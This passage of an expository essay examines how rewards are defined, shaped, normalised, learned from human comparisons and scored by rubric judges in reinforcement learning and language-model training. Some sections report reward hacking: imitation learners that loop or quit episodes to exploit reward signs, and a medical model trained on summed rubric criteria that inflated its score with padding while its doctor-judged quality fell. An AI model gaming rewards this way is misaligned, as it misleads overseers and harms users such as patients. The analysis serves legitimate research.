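### Nothing as the zero

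In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, preferences determine the Markov reward up to a positive factor, so an engineer can rescale the rewards but can't add a constant to them. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility also allows adding a constant, but Bowling and colleagues rule this out by setting the utility of the empty trajectory to 0.

Suppose we gave it a value of $c$ instead, so that the new utility is $u' = u + c$. Substituting this into $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$ gives

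$$u'(t \cdot h) = \big[\,r(t) + c\,(1 - \gamma(t))\,\big] + \gamma(t)\,u'(h)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 20$, every reward rises by 2, as the engineer wanted, but the robot must also receive 20 when it stops. Making both changes preserves all comparisons. The reversal happened because the engineer added 2 to every reward without adding the 20 for stopping.

If the empty trajectory is worth 0, a step has a positive reward exactly when the company prefers that step alone to no step at all. If the company would rather leave the robot switched off than have it drive for one step without delivering, that step must have a negative reward. It also becomes meaningful to say that an injury is a hundred times as bad as a delivery is good. A company that compares only full working days has no such zero, so the claim depends on an arbitrary choice.

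Bowling and colleagues also describe a procedure for finding the rewards. It sorts all single steps, all steps repeated twice and the empty trajectory by preference, then finds their utilities from break-even gambles. A step's reward is its utility above that of the empty trajectory. The discount follows from the repeated step, because $u(t \cdot t) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,r(t)$ and therefore

$$\gamma(t) = \frac{u(t \cdot t)}{u(t)} - 1$$

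For example, if one delivery is worth 5 and two in a row are worth 9.5, the discount factor is 0.9. The formula fails for a step worth 0, and the company would then have to say how much that step reduces the value of a different step that follows it.

### Rewards that are always positive

Imitation learning, in which engineers record an expert instead of writing rewards, shows how much a misplaced zero can matter in practice. In a method called GAIL, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the learner's. Its output $D$ is the estimated probability that a step is the expert's, and the learner's reward rises with $D$. Common formulas for the reward are $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive. After an episode ends, the reward is 0.

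*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that $-\log(1-D)$ therefore favours long episodes and $\log D$ short ones, whatever the expert did. In its smallest example, the expert moves from place 1 to place 2 and then to a goal, while the learner goes back to place 1 once before finishing. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half the steps in each trajectory, so $D$ is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's trajectory and a quarter of the learner's, so $D$ is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The step back earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the loop, so the learner has no reason to stop looping.

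Kostrikov and colleagues then trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on a task where each episode ends when the robot falls. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward and the learner got no information about the expert. The learner still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than one trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward has captured anything about the expert's preferences.

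The same formula failed completely, even with 600 expert trajectories, when a simulated robot arm had to finish a task quickly, either reaching a block or pushing one block next to another. The formula $\log D - \log(1-D)$ allows both positive and negative rewards, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's steps from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and the learner ends episodes to avoid them.

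Kostrikov and colleagues solve this problem by also applying the discriminator to the state after an episode ends and giving that state a learned reward. The demonstrations then determine whether stopping is better or worse than continuing. With this change, the arm quickly learned its tasks from human demonstrations.

### Changes that leave behaviour intact

Engineers sometimes change rewards on purpose to make learning faster. A robot that earns something only on delivery may wander for a long time before its first reward. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way of adding hints that can't change which policy is best, called potential-based shaping. The engineer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which must be 0 for states in which the task has ended. When an action takes the robot from $s$ to $s'$, the new reward is

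$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a trajectory, each potential after the starting one is added at one step and subtracted at the next with the same discount. Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state:

$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

All trajectories from the same starting state change by the same amount, however long they are.

Suppose the delivery robot's potential is minus the number of blocks to the customer, and rewards are not discounted. Each block closer adds 1, each block further away subtracts 1, and driving in a circle adds nothing overall. If the engineer rewards approaching but doesn't penalize retreating, the robot can collect rewards forever by driving toward the customer's house and away again.

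Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked which reward changes various kinds of information can't detect, even with unlimited data from one environment. Leaving aside steps that can't occur there, they proved the following:

| Information | Changes it can't detect |
|---|---|
| Preferences over lotteries of endless trajectories | A change of unit, and shaping with equal potentials at all starting states |
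| The policy of an expert who picks better actions more often, by a known formula | Shaping, and shifting reward between the possible results of an action |
| All the optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows only a change of unit because it assumes preferences over every conceivable trajectory, including preferences between a single step and no steps at all. Skalse and colleagues consider only endless trajectories that can occur from the starting states, and comparisons among these do not determine the potentials.

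The freedom is harmless if the engineers want only the best policy in the same environment. At the crowded crossing, every injury reward below −48 makes the cautious policy better than the hasty one, so −100 and −1,000 lead to the same choice. But learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, and Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the ranking of all policies may then be wise. Shaping preserves the ranking because it changes every policy's expected return by the same amount.

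Moving to a new environment is riskier. Suppose traffic at a fork sends the robot left or right with equal probability. A reward of 10 for ending up on the left and 0 for the right has the same expected value as the reverse, so we can't learn which is correct from any expert's policy in this town. In a town where traffic sends the robot left nine times out of ten, the expected rewards are 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a reward may depend on where an action leads, a reward learned from an expert's policy can have any expected value wherever the new town's traffic differs. Comparisons of whole trajectories would have distinguished left from right.

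Learning from behaviour is harder still if the expert discounts hyperbolically, weighting a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+kt)$. Many experiments suggest that people do this. Skalse and Abate proved that the behaviour of such an expert generally isn't enough to identify the correct optimal policy.

### Speed and comfort

If a step has separate scores for different things, their units can reverse a comparison even when lengths are equal. Suppose the company also runs a driverless taxi and scores each ride for speed and comfort. Ride A scores 2 for speed and 6 for comfort, and ride B scores 5 and 4. Somebody then rewrites the comfort scale so that every score doubles:

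| | Ride A | Ride B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 9 |
| Sum with comfort doubled | 14 | 13 |
| Product | 12 | 20 |
| Product with comfort doubled | 24 | 40 |

If we multiply comfort by $k$, the sums are $2 + 6k$ for ride A and $5 + 4k$ for the other ride, so ride A wins whenever $k$ is above 1.5. Adding the scores assumes that a point of comfort is worth exactly one point of speed, and the separate scores give no support for this.

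Products survive because a change of unit multiplies all products by the same number. Marichal and Mesiar, in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, place this in a general theory that goes back to Luce. The theory requires that an admissible change to the inputs cause only an admissible change to the result. If all inputs have separate units and natural zeros, and the result has a natural zero as well, the only continuous rules are

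$$F(x_1, \dots, x_n) = a\,x_1^{c_1} x_2^{c_2} \cdots x_n^{c_n}$$

When the company chooses the exponents, it still has to decide how much comfort matters, as it did when choosing units. With an exponent of 1 for speed and 3 for comfort, ride A scores 2 × 216 = 432 and ride B scores 5 × 64 = 320, so A wins. This result no longer depends on the unit of comfort. Multiplication also doesn't handle negative rewards sensibly, such as −100 for an injury.

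If the rule must treat all inputs alike, the exponents must be equal. If it must also return $x$ when every input is $x$, then $a = 1$ and each exponent is $1/n$, which gives the geometric mean. János Aczél and Fred Roberts studied such requirements systematically in *On the possible merging functions* (1989). They found that the arithmetic mean is the only possible rule under many combinations of scale types and conditions, and that the geometric mean is the only possible rule under even more.

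### Adding welfare across people

Economists face the same problem when they add up welfare across people instead of rewards across steps. In 1970, Amartya Sen set up a framework for asking what a planner must know about people's utilities to rank outcomes for society. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1976) used this framework to compare sets of axioms that differ mainly in what they assume the planner knows.

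If each person's utility shows only how that person ranks the options, Kenneth Arrow's theorem applies. Under a few mild conditions, the only way to turn people's rankings into a ranking for society is to let one person decide everything. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue that the most promising way to avoid this result is to give the planner more information about welfare.

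To add up welfare in a fixed population, it is enough to measure everyone's welfare in the same unit, even if each person's scale has a different zero. The planner can then compare one person's gain with another's loss without knowing who is better off. If it also makes no difference who has which level of welfare, the sum is the only reasonable rule. Suppose Ann and Ben have welfare (2, 6) in one outcome and (5, 3) in another, so both totals are 8. Moving Ann's zero up by 2 and Ben's up by 3 turns these into (0, 3) and (3, 0). These differ only in who has which number, so the planner must be indifferent between them. Moving the zeros can't change how the planner ranks the outcomes, so the planner must also be indifferent between the original two.

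If one outcome has a larger total than another, we can raise everyone's welfare in the other until the totals are equal. The outcome with the larger total is as good as this improved version, so it is better than the original.

The same argument applies to the robot. If rewards at different steps share a unit but each step has its own zero, and the company doesn't care at which step a given amount of value arises, the plain sum is the only suitable way to combine the rewards.

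When we add up welfare across people, births correspond to extra steps. If we add 2 to each person's welfare, the total rises more in a large population than in a small one, just as it rose more on the detour. *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) shows that when the number of people can vary, the planner needs more information than in a fixed population to avoid impossibility results. Adding up welfare then requires a zero point, which philosophers usually place at a life that is neither better nor worse for a person than no life.

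Adding rewards differs from adding people's welfare in where the common unit comes from. Ann and Ben each have preferences about their own lives, and the planner can't work out from these how to weigh Ann's gain against Ben's loss. The company has preferences about the robot's whole day, so the engineers can ask it what gain in the afternoon would make up for a loss in the morning. They can ask the same about speed and comfort, but they often add scores from separate programs without asking.

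### Normalising several rewards before adding them

Adding up separate scores is now common in training language models, which may earn one reward for a correct answer, another for the right format and a third for keeping it short. Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and each response $i$ gets an advantage that determines how much more or less likely training makes it:

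$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Replacing every $r$ with $ar + b$ changes nothing, so the zero and the unit of the total no longer matter. But the units of the separate rewards still matter if developers add those rewards together before normalizing. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, warns that rewards with high variance can then dominate the total despite the intended weights.

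*MO-GRPO* (2025) and *GDPO* (2026) therefore normalise each reward separately before adding. *GDPO* gives another reason to do this. Suppose a group has two responses, and each response can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO turns them into −0.71 and 0.71. It does the same if the totals are 0 and 2, so a response that earns both rewards is reinforced no more than one that earns a single reward. Normalising separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. GDPO then rescales the results across the whole training batch, which keeps this difference between groups.

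Separate normalisation also prevents the reversal between the taxi rides, because doubling the comfort scores doubles their standard deviation too. But it sets a new exchange rate between speed and comfort. With equal weights, ride A's advantage over ride B is

$$\frac{2}{\text{std(comfort)}} - \frac{3}{\text{std(speed)}}$$

so A wins if the speed scores are more than 1.5 times as spread out as the comfort scores. That depends on the other rides in the group. If a third ride scores 5 for speed and 0 for comfort, the ratio of the spreads is 0.57 and B wins. If the third ride scores 11 and 5 instead, the ratio is 4.58 and A wins. Neither A nor B has changed, and the company's view of how much comfort is worth hasn't either.

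*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes normalising rewards before adding them as a form of implicit weighting, in which conflicting rewards still interfere with one another. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points to correlations between rewards as another source of hidden weight. Suppose two programs both score fluency and always agree, while a third scores accuracy, which is uncorrelated with fluency. When the scores are normalised and added with equal weights, each fluency score has a covariance of 2 with the total and the accuracy score has a covariance of 1, so the total counts fluency twice.

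If a reward is the same for every response in a group, its normalised value is 0 for all of them, so it adds nothing to their totals. When all the responses are equally unsafe, for example, a safety reward has no effect on which of them training encourages, however large its weight.

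## Ranked and pairwise judgements turned into rewards

The scores in these examples began as numbers. People who judge a robot's day or a chatbot's answer usually give only a grade, or say which of two things is better. Engineers have to turn these judgements into numbers before they can add them, and the numbers they choose can change which behaviour ranks highest.

### Codes for grades

Suppose customers grade every delivery as bad, fair or good, and the engineers replace the grades with numbers, or codes. Any increasing codes keep the order of the grades, but they can change the order of the totals:

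| | Total with codes 0, 1, 3 | Total with codes 0, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| *Good, bad* | 3 | 3 |
| *Fair, fair* | 2 | 4 |

The same problem arises with gambles. In *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021) consider a medical treatment that leaves a patient healthy, unchanged or dead. Suppose it cures 80% of patients and kills the rest. If *healthy* is coded as 1 and *dead* as 0, treatment has an expected score of 0.8, which is better than no treatment if *unchanged* is coded as 0.5, but worse if it is coded as 0.9. At 0.5, one cure makes up for one death; at 0.9, it takes nine. Joppen and Fürnkranz point out that every numerical code sets some such exchange rate. The ranking can't determine the rate, but a break-even gamble could, as at the crowded crossing.

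Some comparisons come out the same under every code. Let the codes be $c_0 < c_1 < c_2$, and write the total of $n$ graded steps as

$$n\,c_0 + (c_1 - c_0)\,N_{\text{fair or better}} + (c_2 - c_1)\,N_{\text{good}}$$

where each $N$ is a number of steps. Both gaps between codes are positive. If one trajectory has at least as many steps graded fair or better as another, and at least as many graded good, its total is at least as large whatever the codes are. If it is ahead on one count and behind on the other, we can decide the comparison either way by making one of the gaps large enough. *Good, bad* has one step that is fair or better and one that is good, while *fair, fair* has two and none, so their order depends on the codes.

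This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance, and it also applies to lotteries if we replace the counts with probabilities. It lets us rank more pairs of trajectories than comparing them step by step does. For example, *good, bad* dominates *bad, fair* even though its second step is worse. We can rank these extra pairs because we assume that a good delivery is worth the same at every step.

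### Decision processes with grades

Dominance leaves many policies unranked, so a robot needs more information to choose between them. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) studies this problem in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. In one example, with a discount factor of 0.5, an agent can either collect a small reward at every step or go for a big one, which half the time means spending a step with no reward before it can try again. If the big reward is 2, the small one 1 and no reward 0, going for the big one is better, with an expected discounted total of 3.2 against 2. If the values are 10, 9 and 0, the small one is better, by 18 to 16. Going for the big reward is better only when it is more than 1.25 times the small one,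 and the order of the rewards doesn't determine whether it is.

Weng's model assigns no numbers to the grades and describes each trajectory by how often each grade occurs in it, with later steps discounted. If preferences over these counts are complete and transitive, don't change when the same grade is added to both sides of a comparison, and satisfy an Archimedean condition, then each grade can be given a value so that trajectories rank by the discounted sum of their grades' values. The theorem doesn't determine these values, so Weng proposes getting them from a reference point, such as a path that people consider acceptable or the recorded games of a good human player. A grade's value is the share of steps in the reference that it equals or beats.

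Suppose the reference is an experienced courier whose deliveries are 20% bad, 60% fair and 20% good. Bad, fair and good are then worth 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and *fair, fair* beats *good, bad* by 1.6 to 1.2. If the courier's deliveries were 20% bad, 20% fair and 60% good, the values would be 0.2, 0.4 and 1, and *good, bad* would win by 1.2 to 0.8. A robot that maximises these totals also maximises the chance that a random one of its steps is at least as good as a random one of the courier's. This gives the numbers a clear meaning, but a company may have no reason to care about a grade in proportion to how often a courier gets it. Weng concedes in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* that the method moves the difficulty from choosing rewards to choosing a reference. The same paper shows that engineers who use evenly spaced codes have in effect chosen a reference in which all grades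 are equally common.

We might try to do without a reference and prefer whichever policy more often gets the better grade when we compare the two directly. Weng shows that this can lead in a circle. With five grades from 1 (best) to 5, consider three policies:

- Policy A gets grade 2 in 51% of steps and grade 5 in the rest.
- Policy B always gets grade 3.
- Policy C gets grade 1 in 49% of steps and grade 4 in the rest.

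A beats B 51% of the time, B beats C 51% of the time, and C beats A 74% of the time.

Ranking policies by their median grade doesn't require assigning numbers to the grades, and it can't produce circular rankings. But the median ignores grades far from the middle, so a policy that injures somebody in 49% of steps can have the same median grade as one that injures nobody.

### Learning from grades

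Between 2019 and 2021, a group in Darmstadt built learning methods that use only the order of rewards. One is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method behind the Go program AlphaGo. The standard method simulates many continuations of a game and averages the scores that follow each move. The new version picks the move whose simulated outcomes most often beat those of the other moves. In an earlier paper, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) show how the two rules can disagree. If one move leads to scores of 0.1, 1 and 0.1 and another to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25, the first has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3, but the second has the higher score in two thirds of the pairwise comparisons.

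In the 2021 experiments, the methods played seven video games with four computing budgets. The ordinal version had an average rank of 1.6 among five methods, compared with 2.5 for the standard version. The standard version needed numerical rewards, so Joppen and Fürnkranz divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal thirds for lost, unfinished and won games. They acknowledge that other numbers would have changed the standard version's results and could probably have improved them.

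Counting wins ignores how bad the losses are. The ordinal rule would choose a treatment that cures 51% of patients and kills 49% over no treatment. In a simulation with 500 patients and four options, one of which cured 80% of patients and killed the rest, about 84 patients died under the ordinal method at the setting that gave the highest average well-being, and about 80 died under the standard method. A third method, which first discarded treatments that led to significantly more deaths, had as few as 2.4 deaths, with an average well-being of 0.70 instead of 0.78. For this method, the designers had to specify that death belongs in a separate category from other outcomes, which is information a ranking doesn't contain.

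Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to neural networks. For each action, their learner predicts how often each grade will follow, and it chooses the action most likely to get a better grade than a random alternative. They compared it with a standard learner, before and after subtracting the lowest reward from every reward and dividing the results by 100. In Acrobot, where the learner must swing up a two-part pendulum, both learners succeeded in nearly all games after 1,000 rounds of training, but with the changed rewards the standard learner succeeded in only about 60%.

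This is weaker evidence for ordinal rewards than it looks. Subtracting a constant and dividing by 100 can't reverse a comparison between trajectories of equal length, unlike the change from 0, 1, 3 to 0, 2, 3. The standard learner did poorly because of the small rewards or the shifted zero, and better tuning might have fixed that.

### From choices to numbers

Developers of language models mostly collect comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each response a number that predicts these choices. This is the first stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A choice contains even less information than a grade, but the differences between the resulting rewards are meaningful, at least in theory.

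The differences come from a model of how people err, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the derivation that Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use, an annotator has a utility $u_A$ for response A and $u_B$ for response B. At the moment of choosing, a random error is added to each, and the annotator picks the larger result. The errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of an error below $z$ is $e^{-e^{-z}}$. Suppose A's utility plus its error comes to $v$. The chance that B's is lower is $e^{-e^{u_B - v}}$. Averaging over all values of $v$ gives

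$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \int e^{u_A - v}\, e^{-e^{u_A - v}}\, e^{-e^{u_B - v}}\, dv = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B}}$$

and we can solve this for the difference in utility, where $p$ is the share of choices that go to A:

$$u_A - u_B = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If annotators choose A over B in 73% of cases, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and if they choose A in 88% of cases, its reward is 2 higher.

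Without errors, everyone who prefers A would always choose it, whether it was slightly better or much better, and their choices would give us only a ranking. We can therefore infer the size of a difference only from how often people contradict themselves or one another, together with an assumption about how their errors are distributed.

The assumption about how annotators' errors are distributed matters when we add up rewards. Suppose two chatbots answer the same five questions. Annotators choose the first chatbot's answer 99% of the time on one question and the second's 75% of the time on each of the other four. The Bradley–Terry model gives the first chatbot a reward lead of 4.60 on the one question and the second a lead of 1.10 on each of the others, so the first has the higher total by 0.20. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, as in an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone,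 the leads are 2.33 and 0.67, and the second chatbot has the higher total by 0.37.

People's choices could in principle show which shape is right, but the two models make very similar predictions. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the first model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time and the second predicts 91%. Detecting that difference would take a few thousand votes between A and C.

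Reward differences in the Bradley–Terry model measure how reliably people choose one response over another, which need not match how much they care. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a typo to an otherwise identical one with a typo, so the model gives the typo a large penalty. The model does not ensure that its reward differences agree with the break-even gambles the same people would name.

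### A constant for every prompt

Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ changes neither the differences between those rewards nor the predicted choices. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves that when some rewards fit the choices for a prompt exactly, and chains of comparisons connect all the responses, the choices determine the rewards except for this constant, which is separate for each prompt.

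The constant is harmless when a chatbot gives a single answer, because training only has to compare answers to the same prompt. Algorithms such as GRPO subtract the group's average anyway, which removes the constant. It causes problems if we add up rewards over a conversation, because what the chatbot says affects what the user asks next.

Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form. The chatbot can give a quick answer that leaves something out, after which the user comes back to complain, or a full answer, after which the user asks about the next form. Annotators slightly prefer the quick answer when they see only the first turn. The last column shows the totals after we add 3 to the reward of every possible reply to the question about the next form:

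| First reply and what follows | Reward of first reply | Reward of best second reply | Total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer, then a complaint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Full answer, then the next form | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Both sets of rewards predict the same choices for all three prompts but favour different openings for the chatbot. If the two openings lead to prompts $x$ and $x'$, changing the constants changes the difference between the totals by $c(x) - c(x')$, which can be any number. Both conversations have two turns, but equal length doesn't remove this problem. It helped with the robot because the rewards for every hour of its day were measured from the same zero point in both trajectories.

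A reward model gives every reply a definite number, so engineers can compute the totals without noticing the problem. Each number includes a constant for its prompt, but no comparison tested that constant, so it depends on how the network happened to generalise. Setting the average reward for every prompt to zero doesn't solve the problem. This assumes that an average reply to a complaint is as good an outcome as an average reply to a satisfied user, so the chatbot loses no reward by provoking complaints.

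Unlike the intermediate potentials in reward shaping, the prompts' constants don't cancel when rewards are summed over a conversation. Determining them would require annotators to compare whole conversations that start from the same prompt and then diverge.

### Choosing between two clips

In robotics and games, annotators often compare short clips of longer trajectories. A 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized the usual assumption that people choose by the sum of the rewards in each clip, with errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model. W. Bradley Knox and co-authors proposed instead that people choose the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose actions come closer to the best available. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares both assumptions with a third, in which people add to the sum their own estimate of the rewards that would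 follow the clip.

Suppose again that the delivery robot earns −1 for each step on the road and 5 for the step on which it delivers, without discounting. It is four steps from finishing a delivery. In one clip it drives two blocks towards the customer, and in the other it drives two blocks away:

| | Towards the customer | Away from the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −2 | −2 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |
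| Sum plus value of what follows | 2 | −2 |

If people choose by the sum, they will pick each clip half the time. Under either of the other readings, they will pick the first clip about 98% of the time, which seems much more likely.

Suppose people choose by regret, but a learner assumes that they choose by the sum. The learner can explain the 98% only by giving each step towards the customer a reward 2 higher than each step away. This mistakes what people want, since they care about the delivery and approaching the customer is only a means to it. The mistake does limited harm in the same streets, because the negative of regret, which researchers call the advantage, has the same optimal policies as the original reward. The advantage is the original reward after shaping with each state's best achievable value as its potential, and such shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal.

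But if all the clips have the same length, adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the comparisons, so they can't determine that constant. The learned rewards could be 0 for a step towards the destination and −2 for a step away, or they could be 3 and 1. With 3 and 1, the robot earns more by never arriving. The learned rewards also depend on the map. If a bridge on the best route closes, the robot still earns rewards for driving up to it.

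Assuming that people choose by regret when they actually choose by the sum can be just as bad. People would split evenly between the two clips, and the learner would infer that driving towards the customer is no better than driving away, and therefore that the delivery is worth nothing.

Marklund and Van Roy object that the regret reading requires people to know how the world works. In their example, a robot in a grid should quickly reach a treasure on the right. The annotator wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so they prefer a clip in which it moves left. A learner that has the correct map and assumes the preference reflects regret must infer that something on the left is valuable.

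With the third reading, the learner fits one function for rewards and another for the person's estimates of what follows, and the false belief ends up in the estimates. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the reward function then represents the person's preferences in tasks that never end. This also holds if people choose by the sum, because their estimates can then be zero. The proof assumes that a Markov reward represents these preferences, so the method can separate goals from beliefs but can't be used to test whether the goals are additive.

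### Annotators who disagree

Reward models usually learn from the pooled choices of many people. Suppose three annotators rank three responses, each without any errors:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each ranking is transitive, but the majority goes round in a circle, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in the 18th century. Dong and colleagues use the same shares to show that no reward can fit. Each preference requires a difference of $\log 2$, so the three differences should add up to $3 \log 2$. But the differences between any three numbers, taken round in a circle, add up to zero:

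$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

If all the pairs are equally common, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward. The reward model then represents three people with firm opinions as a single person who is indifferent among A, B and C.

Dong and colleagues show that a larger reward model can do worse than a smaller one. A reward model first summarises each response as a list of features. If the features can't distinguish two responses, the model has to give both the same reward, which loses information. With more features, it can tell more responses apart, but there are also more circular preferences that it can't fit. Dong and colleagues split the excess error exactly into a part from lost information and a part from circular preferences. They measured both on invented data and on people's preferences among jokes, kinds of sushi and chatbot answers. As they added more features,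 the first part fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

Annotators may also be unable to choose because the responses are good in different ways. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) say in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that developers commonly discard such pairs. They propose a model with four possible answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Each trajectory has several utilities, such as one for speed and one for comfort. The chance of a clear preference depends on the sum of the differences between the two trajectories' utilities, and the chance of *incomparable* depends on how much those differences vary.

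Suppose one taxi ride is better by 3 on speed and worse by 3 on comfort. These differences sum to zero, so the ordinary model predicts an even split, just as it does for two identical rides. With typical settings, the new model gives *incomparable* a probability of 94%. Learning several utilities is harder, though. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases has a convex loss function, so a fitting procedure may settle on a solution that isn't the best.

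### Differences that people overlook

A 60–40 split can mean that two answers are nearly equally good, or that one is much better but few people notice why, as when the worse answer contains a plausible factual mistake. Xing represents this by multiplying each difference in utility by a number for how much people notice it. We can estimate only the product from the choices. A small difference that everyone notices and a large one that hardly anyone notices can therefore produce the same data, however many votes we collect.

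This can reverse a ranking even if the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. B and C might be worded alike except for an obvious error in C, while A takes a different approach and is hard to compare with either. Suppose A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. If each pair is equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average share of wins. A averages 60% and B averages 64%, so B gets the highest reward even though most people prefer A to B.

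Unequal attention can also produce circles. Xing looked for them in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was circular. If the votes followed a single score per model, chance would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. Single scores therefore don't fully explain the votes, but the best-fitting ones lose only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. The result weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. The votes also mix many people and prompts, so the circles could come from disagreement as easily as from unequal attention.

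Xing also analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The true difference was known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is different from judging answers, but the result suggests that developers could learn more about the size of a difference by recording how long annotators take.

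### Adding a judge's scores

In many training runs, a language model now replaces the annotator. It scores each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the reward is the sum of the weighted scores. This brings back the problems of coded grades. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), for example, scores of 4 and 2 on criteria with weights of 10 and 5 contribute 50 points. Scores of 3 and 4 would also contribute 50. If the top grade counted as 5 instead of 4, the first pair of scores would contribute 60 points and the second 55.

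The weights determine how much of one criterion makes up for a shortfall in another, and designers usually set them by judgement. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build financial spreadsheets, states openly that its weights were set this way. They range from 0.08% for the right file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation, a ratio of about 130. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes checking such weights against a panel of experts. One check is whether the weights rank the criteria as the experts do. Another is how much of the total score an answer can keep after failing one criterion that the experts consider essential.

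Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges whose score is the log odds of answering "yes" when asked whether an answer meets a criterion. It defines a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average of those that don't. Suppose three criteria have gains of 30, 10 and 10. An answer that meets only the first will typically beat one that meets the other two, merely because the judge is more confident about the first criterion. In one dataset, the judge ranked 99% of pairs correctly when the gains favoured the better answer and 86% when they favoured the worse one.

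Rankings got worse when Fan and colleagues used correct labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain. The share of groups of answers that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because rescaling a criterion with a small gain also magnifies its random errors. Reducing every score to yes or no lowered the share to 31.4%. Limiting how far any single criterion can separate two answers worked best. However, a ranking counted as correct if answers meeting more criteria ranked higher, which assumes that the criteria matter equally and that their values add up.

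*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows what can happen when a sum of rewards doesn't represent what people want. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on medical questions with a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. Its score on criteria of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors wrote about whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient. The answers also became four times as long. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

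Because the rewards were summed, the model could raise its total by adding minor advice. A reminder to drink enough can add as much to the total as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and it is much easier to write. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, mentioning one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

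Shortening the answers by 42% left the doctors' score unchanged, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Putting the same criteria into groups, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered a third of the loss. A fuller version, which also cancels a group's points for serious failures such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8 on the doctors' criteria and 35.0 on the others. That is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The problem is not universal, however. In creative writing, two other language models, judging without a rubric, preferred the answers of the model trained on the sum.

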